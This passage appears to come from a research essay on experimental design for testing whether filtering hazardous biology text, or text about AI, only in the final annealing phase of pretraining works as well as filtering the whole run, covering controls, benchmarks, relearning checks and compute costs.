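*R* = [*S*(U, U) − *S*(U, F)] / [*S*(U, U) − *S*(F, F)].

An *R* of 0 means that the late filter did nothing, and 1 means that it did as much as filtering the whole run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unfiltered model scores 40, the model filtered only in the final phase scores 38, the model filtered only in the main stage scores 33, and the fully filtered model scores 30. Then *R* is (40 − 38)/(40 − 30), or 0.2.

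With the same invented numbers, the main-stage filter alone produces 7/10 of the combined effect. The two filters' fractions add up to 9/10, so the remaining tenth appears only when both filters are on. An interaction like this seems likely in practice, because a fact that appears in both stages stays out of the model only if both filters catch it.

A fraction like 0.2 would be hard to measure. The multiple-choice test in *Deep Ignorance* has 868 questions. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 1.5 points. A measured difference of 2 points would then be compatible with anything from no effect to half of the whole-run effect.

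Counting right answers also misses changes in confidence, since a model can become much less sure of an answer and still pick it. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, prefer the Brier score, which changes smoothly with the model's confidence. It adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Loss on unseen papers about the topic would serve the same purpose, and a team could convert it into loss-matched compute.

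### What the runs must have in common

All four models need the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule. A filter that deletes documents without replacing them shortens the final phase, so the filtered model would also get less training. The schedule can also hide an effect. Bergsma and colleagues traced the failure of Meta's maths annealing to a learning rate near zero, and removing text under such a schedule would look harmless.

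Choosing the replacement text is harder. When O'Brien and colleagues deleted every flagged document, they filled the gap by repeating a small part of the remaining text, and Tice and colleagues also repeated text they had kept. In a curated final phase rich in academic papers, replacing deleted virology papers this way would reduce the share of science as well as virology. Harmless papers of similar length would be a better replacement.

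A placebo filter would check whether the replacement worked. It would delete randomly chosen documents with the same sources and lengths as the flagged ones, then fill the gap in the same way. If the placebo lowered the topic score as much as the real filter did, the subject of the deleted text wouldn't be the cause of the drop.

Another control would use more of the main stage's ordinary web text in the final phase. As in the OLMo 2 experiments, this would separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the curated mixture.

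Repeating each run with the data in a different order matters because it shows how much scores vary by chance. EleutherAI's finished models without post-training safeguards scored from 47 to 54 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which has nothing to do with pathogens. The two highest scores came from models with the milder final-phase filter, so the replacement text may have made the difference, but with one run for each combination it could equally be chance. Walsh and colleagues ran three data orders for each of several mixtures. Ostapenko and colleagues ran two for their baseline and one for everything else, to save compute.

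Running the four combinations, the placebo and the web-text control with three orders each would require 18 final phases and take about 25,600 hours, or 1.6 times as long as a full training run. A team with less money could drop the controls and the filtered checkpoint, and compare three filtered with three unfiltered final phases from the unfiltered checkpoint. That would take 8,500 hours and still measure the effect of late filtering directly.

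These repeats would all share one main stage, so they wouldn't capture how much that stage varies. Each new main stage would add 14,200 hours.

### Questions that resist guessing

WMDP-Bio, the usual test of proxy knowledge, is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and that three models shown only the answer choices scored 50 to 55 per cent. They removed the 405 questions that all three models got right this way, which left 868.

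Even on those questions, scores depend partly on familiarity with the format. Ostapenko and colleagues added multiple-choice questions to Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine and included the articles in annealing runs. Scores on multiple-choice medical tests rose a good deal, but scores on the cloze version hardly changed. A late filter that happened to remove question-and-answer text could therefore lower a multiple-choice score without removing any knowledge.

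O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the multiple-choice format caused the gap in WMDP-Bio scores between their filtered and unfiltered models. They trained one of each on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both gained about 2 points, so the format didn't cause the gap. A team testing late filtering could run the same check.

The question format could decide the result. In the published models, the final phase raised the unfiltered model's cloze score by only 0.3 points, while filtering the whole run changed the score by 11.9 points. Unless a late filter also makes the model forget what it learned earlier, *R* can't exceed about 0.02 on the cloze questions. By the same reasoning, the limit on the multiple-choice questions is 0.62. The team should name its main measure before training, and the cloze score is the safer choice.

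### Is the knowledge gone or only unused?

If the late-filtered model scores lower, a short round of retraining would show whether it has lost the knowledge or just stopped producing it. O'Brien and colleagues' full retraining test took 17 hours on two H200 chips. Its first 500 steps would take under an hour and should be enough for a first look.

The useful comparison is how fast each model relearns the filtered knowledge. If the late-filtered model reaches the unfiltered model's score within a few hundred steps while the fully filtered model stays near chance, the knowledge was still in the weights. Lee and colleagues saw this pattern with Korean. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles would be a second check, since a model couldn't learn the filtered knowledge from them and any rise in its score would have to come from what it already knew.

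### The same test for dispositions

For dispositions, Tice and colleagues have already trained the fully filtered and fully unfiltered models, at about 20,000 H100-hours each. Their unfiltered model started from the public *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint, so the late-filtered version could too. Based on its share of tokens, each new mid-training stage would take about 1,800 H100-hours, and probably somewhat more because its documents are longer.

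Every model should get the same post-training and be tested both before and after it. The team's conversation training used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the full run, so repeating it takes little compute. Their eight versions of each prompt are also worth keeping, because they vary the wording and swap the order of the two answers, and either can affect a model's choice.

The recovered fraction would be of little use for the finished assistants, because dividing a small, noisy difference by the 4 points that whole-run filtering achieved could give almost any answer. Reporting the difference in percentage points would be clearer.

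The blocklist also removes neutral and favourable text about AI, so the replacement text needs to be chosen carefully. One version of the final phase should replace the deleted text with ordinary web pages and another with neutral text about AI. Tice and colleagues also report that their models' dispositions persisted through further, harmless training, and a fair test should check whether the new models' dispositions do too.

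### Short annealing runs as tests of a dataset

Developers already run dozens of short final phases to decide which datasets to include. According to *Does your data spark joy?* (Blakeney, Paul and colleagues, 2024), a small specialised dataset may change scores on hard tests only in training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Annealing a partly trained model in a short final phase shows the change sooner. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's tests on a half-trained model were more efficient than training a series of models of different sizes for every small dataset.

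Walsh and colleagues ran much shorter versions of the final phase, which they called microanneals, usually mixing a mathematical source with roughly the same amount of web text. Nineteen of these runs used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full final phases would use for their 7-billion-parameter model.

*Olmo 3* added a baseline trained only on web text to separate the effect of the data from that of the falling learning rate. Its standard test, called a microanneal, trains on 5 billion tokens of the new dataset and 5 billion of web text, and the baseline trains on 10 billion tokens of web text. *Olmo 3* assessed 25 mathematical sources in 80 microanneals and kept five. It then tried promising datasets in versions of the full 100-billion-token mixture, and also tested the resulting models after instruction tuning.

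How well do the rankings carry over to longer runs? Walsh and colleagues found that sources that did well alone remained effective in the full mixture. *Zyda-2* (2024), which introduces a web dataset, reports that annealing a trained model gave a clearer signal than training small models from scratch. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that, at standard learning rates, small models' ranking of datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with larger models' ranking, though very low learning rates improved it.

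But the most direct evidence suggests that a short run can lead to the wrong choice of dataset for a long final phase, even when it measures the short-run benefit correctly. Ostapenko and colleagues annealed a 7-billion-parameter model for between 2 and 75 billion tokens, with a tenth of each mixture drawn from the source under test. They measured each source's benefit by subtracting the score of an equally long run on the original mixture. For medicine, web text rewritten by a language model did better than carefully filtered web text in short runs but worse in longer ones. They suspect that the rewritten text was too repetitive to keep helping.

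### Why a good test of adding data may be a poor test of removing it

A microanneal could also be used to test a late filter. A run of ten billion tokens would take under 300 hours. A positive result would be interesting, but finding no effect would be very weak evidence that the filter doesn't work.

The OLMo 2 team's maths runs show why. One copy of a small set of mathematics raised the school maths score by 35 points, but four copies raised it by only 1.5 points more. Going from four copies to one therefore removed three-quarters of the exposures, yet made a difference well within the noise. Training on a dataset that is new to the model can raise a score sharply in a short run, but if the model has already trained on millions of documents about a topic, removing a little of that exposure hardly changes the score.

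*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) adds a related reason. The researchers resumed training for 10,000 steps from checkpoints a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a run, with examples grouped by when a reference model had learned them. Corrupting some groups barely changed the results, so those examples were no more useful than noise at that stage. The most useful examples were those the model was about to learn. These changed as training went on, so an example that seems dispensable in a short late window may have been essential earlier.

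Forgetting also takes time, and a microanneal is very short. A test of removing data should therefore run as long as the final phase it is meant to represent. It should also include the retraining check, which tests of added data don't need.

### The cost of the filter itself

Classification would account for little of the compute in a fair test. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that applying their two-stage filter to the whole run added 0.83 per cent to the training compute, compared with 0.61 per cent when the classifier reviewed only the final phase's documents. Most of the added compute went into building the filter, chiefly into using a large language model to produce training data for the classifier. That work is needed whether the filter covers the whole run or only the final phase. The team left the keyword blocklist out of the estimate because it runs on ordinary processors and needs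 very little compute.

These percentages count arithmetic operations. Filtering takes a larger share of chip time, perhaps because a small classifier uses large chips inefficiently. The full filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 chip-hours, which is 18 per cent of the time for a training run. If that time divides between the stages as the classifier's compute does, filtering only the final phase would save up to 2,600 chip-hours. A developer could also reuse the labels for every later model trained on the same corpus.

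The larger saving comes from not retraining. A developer who already has an unfiltered main-stage checkpoint can filter the final phase without repeating the main stage, which saves about 14,200 hours for a model like these. A developer who hasn't started training has to run the main stage anyway, so filtering just the final phase saves only the work of classifying the main-stage data.
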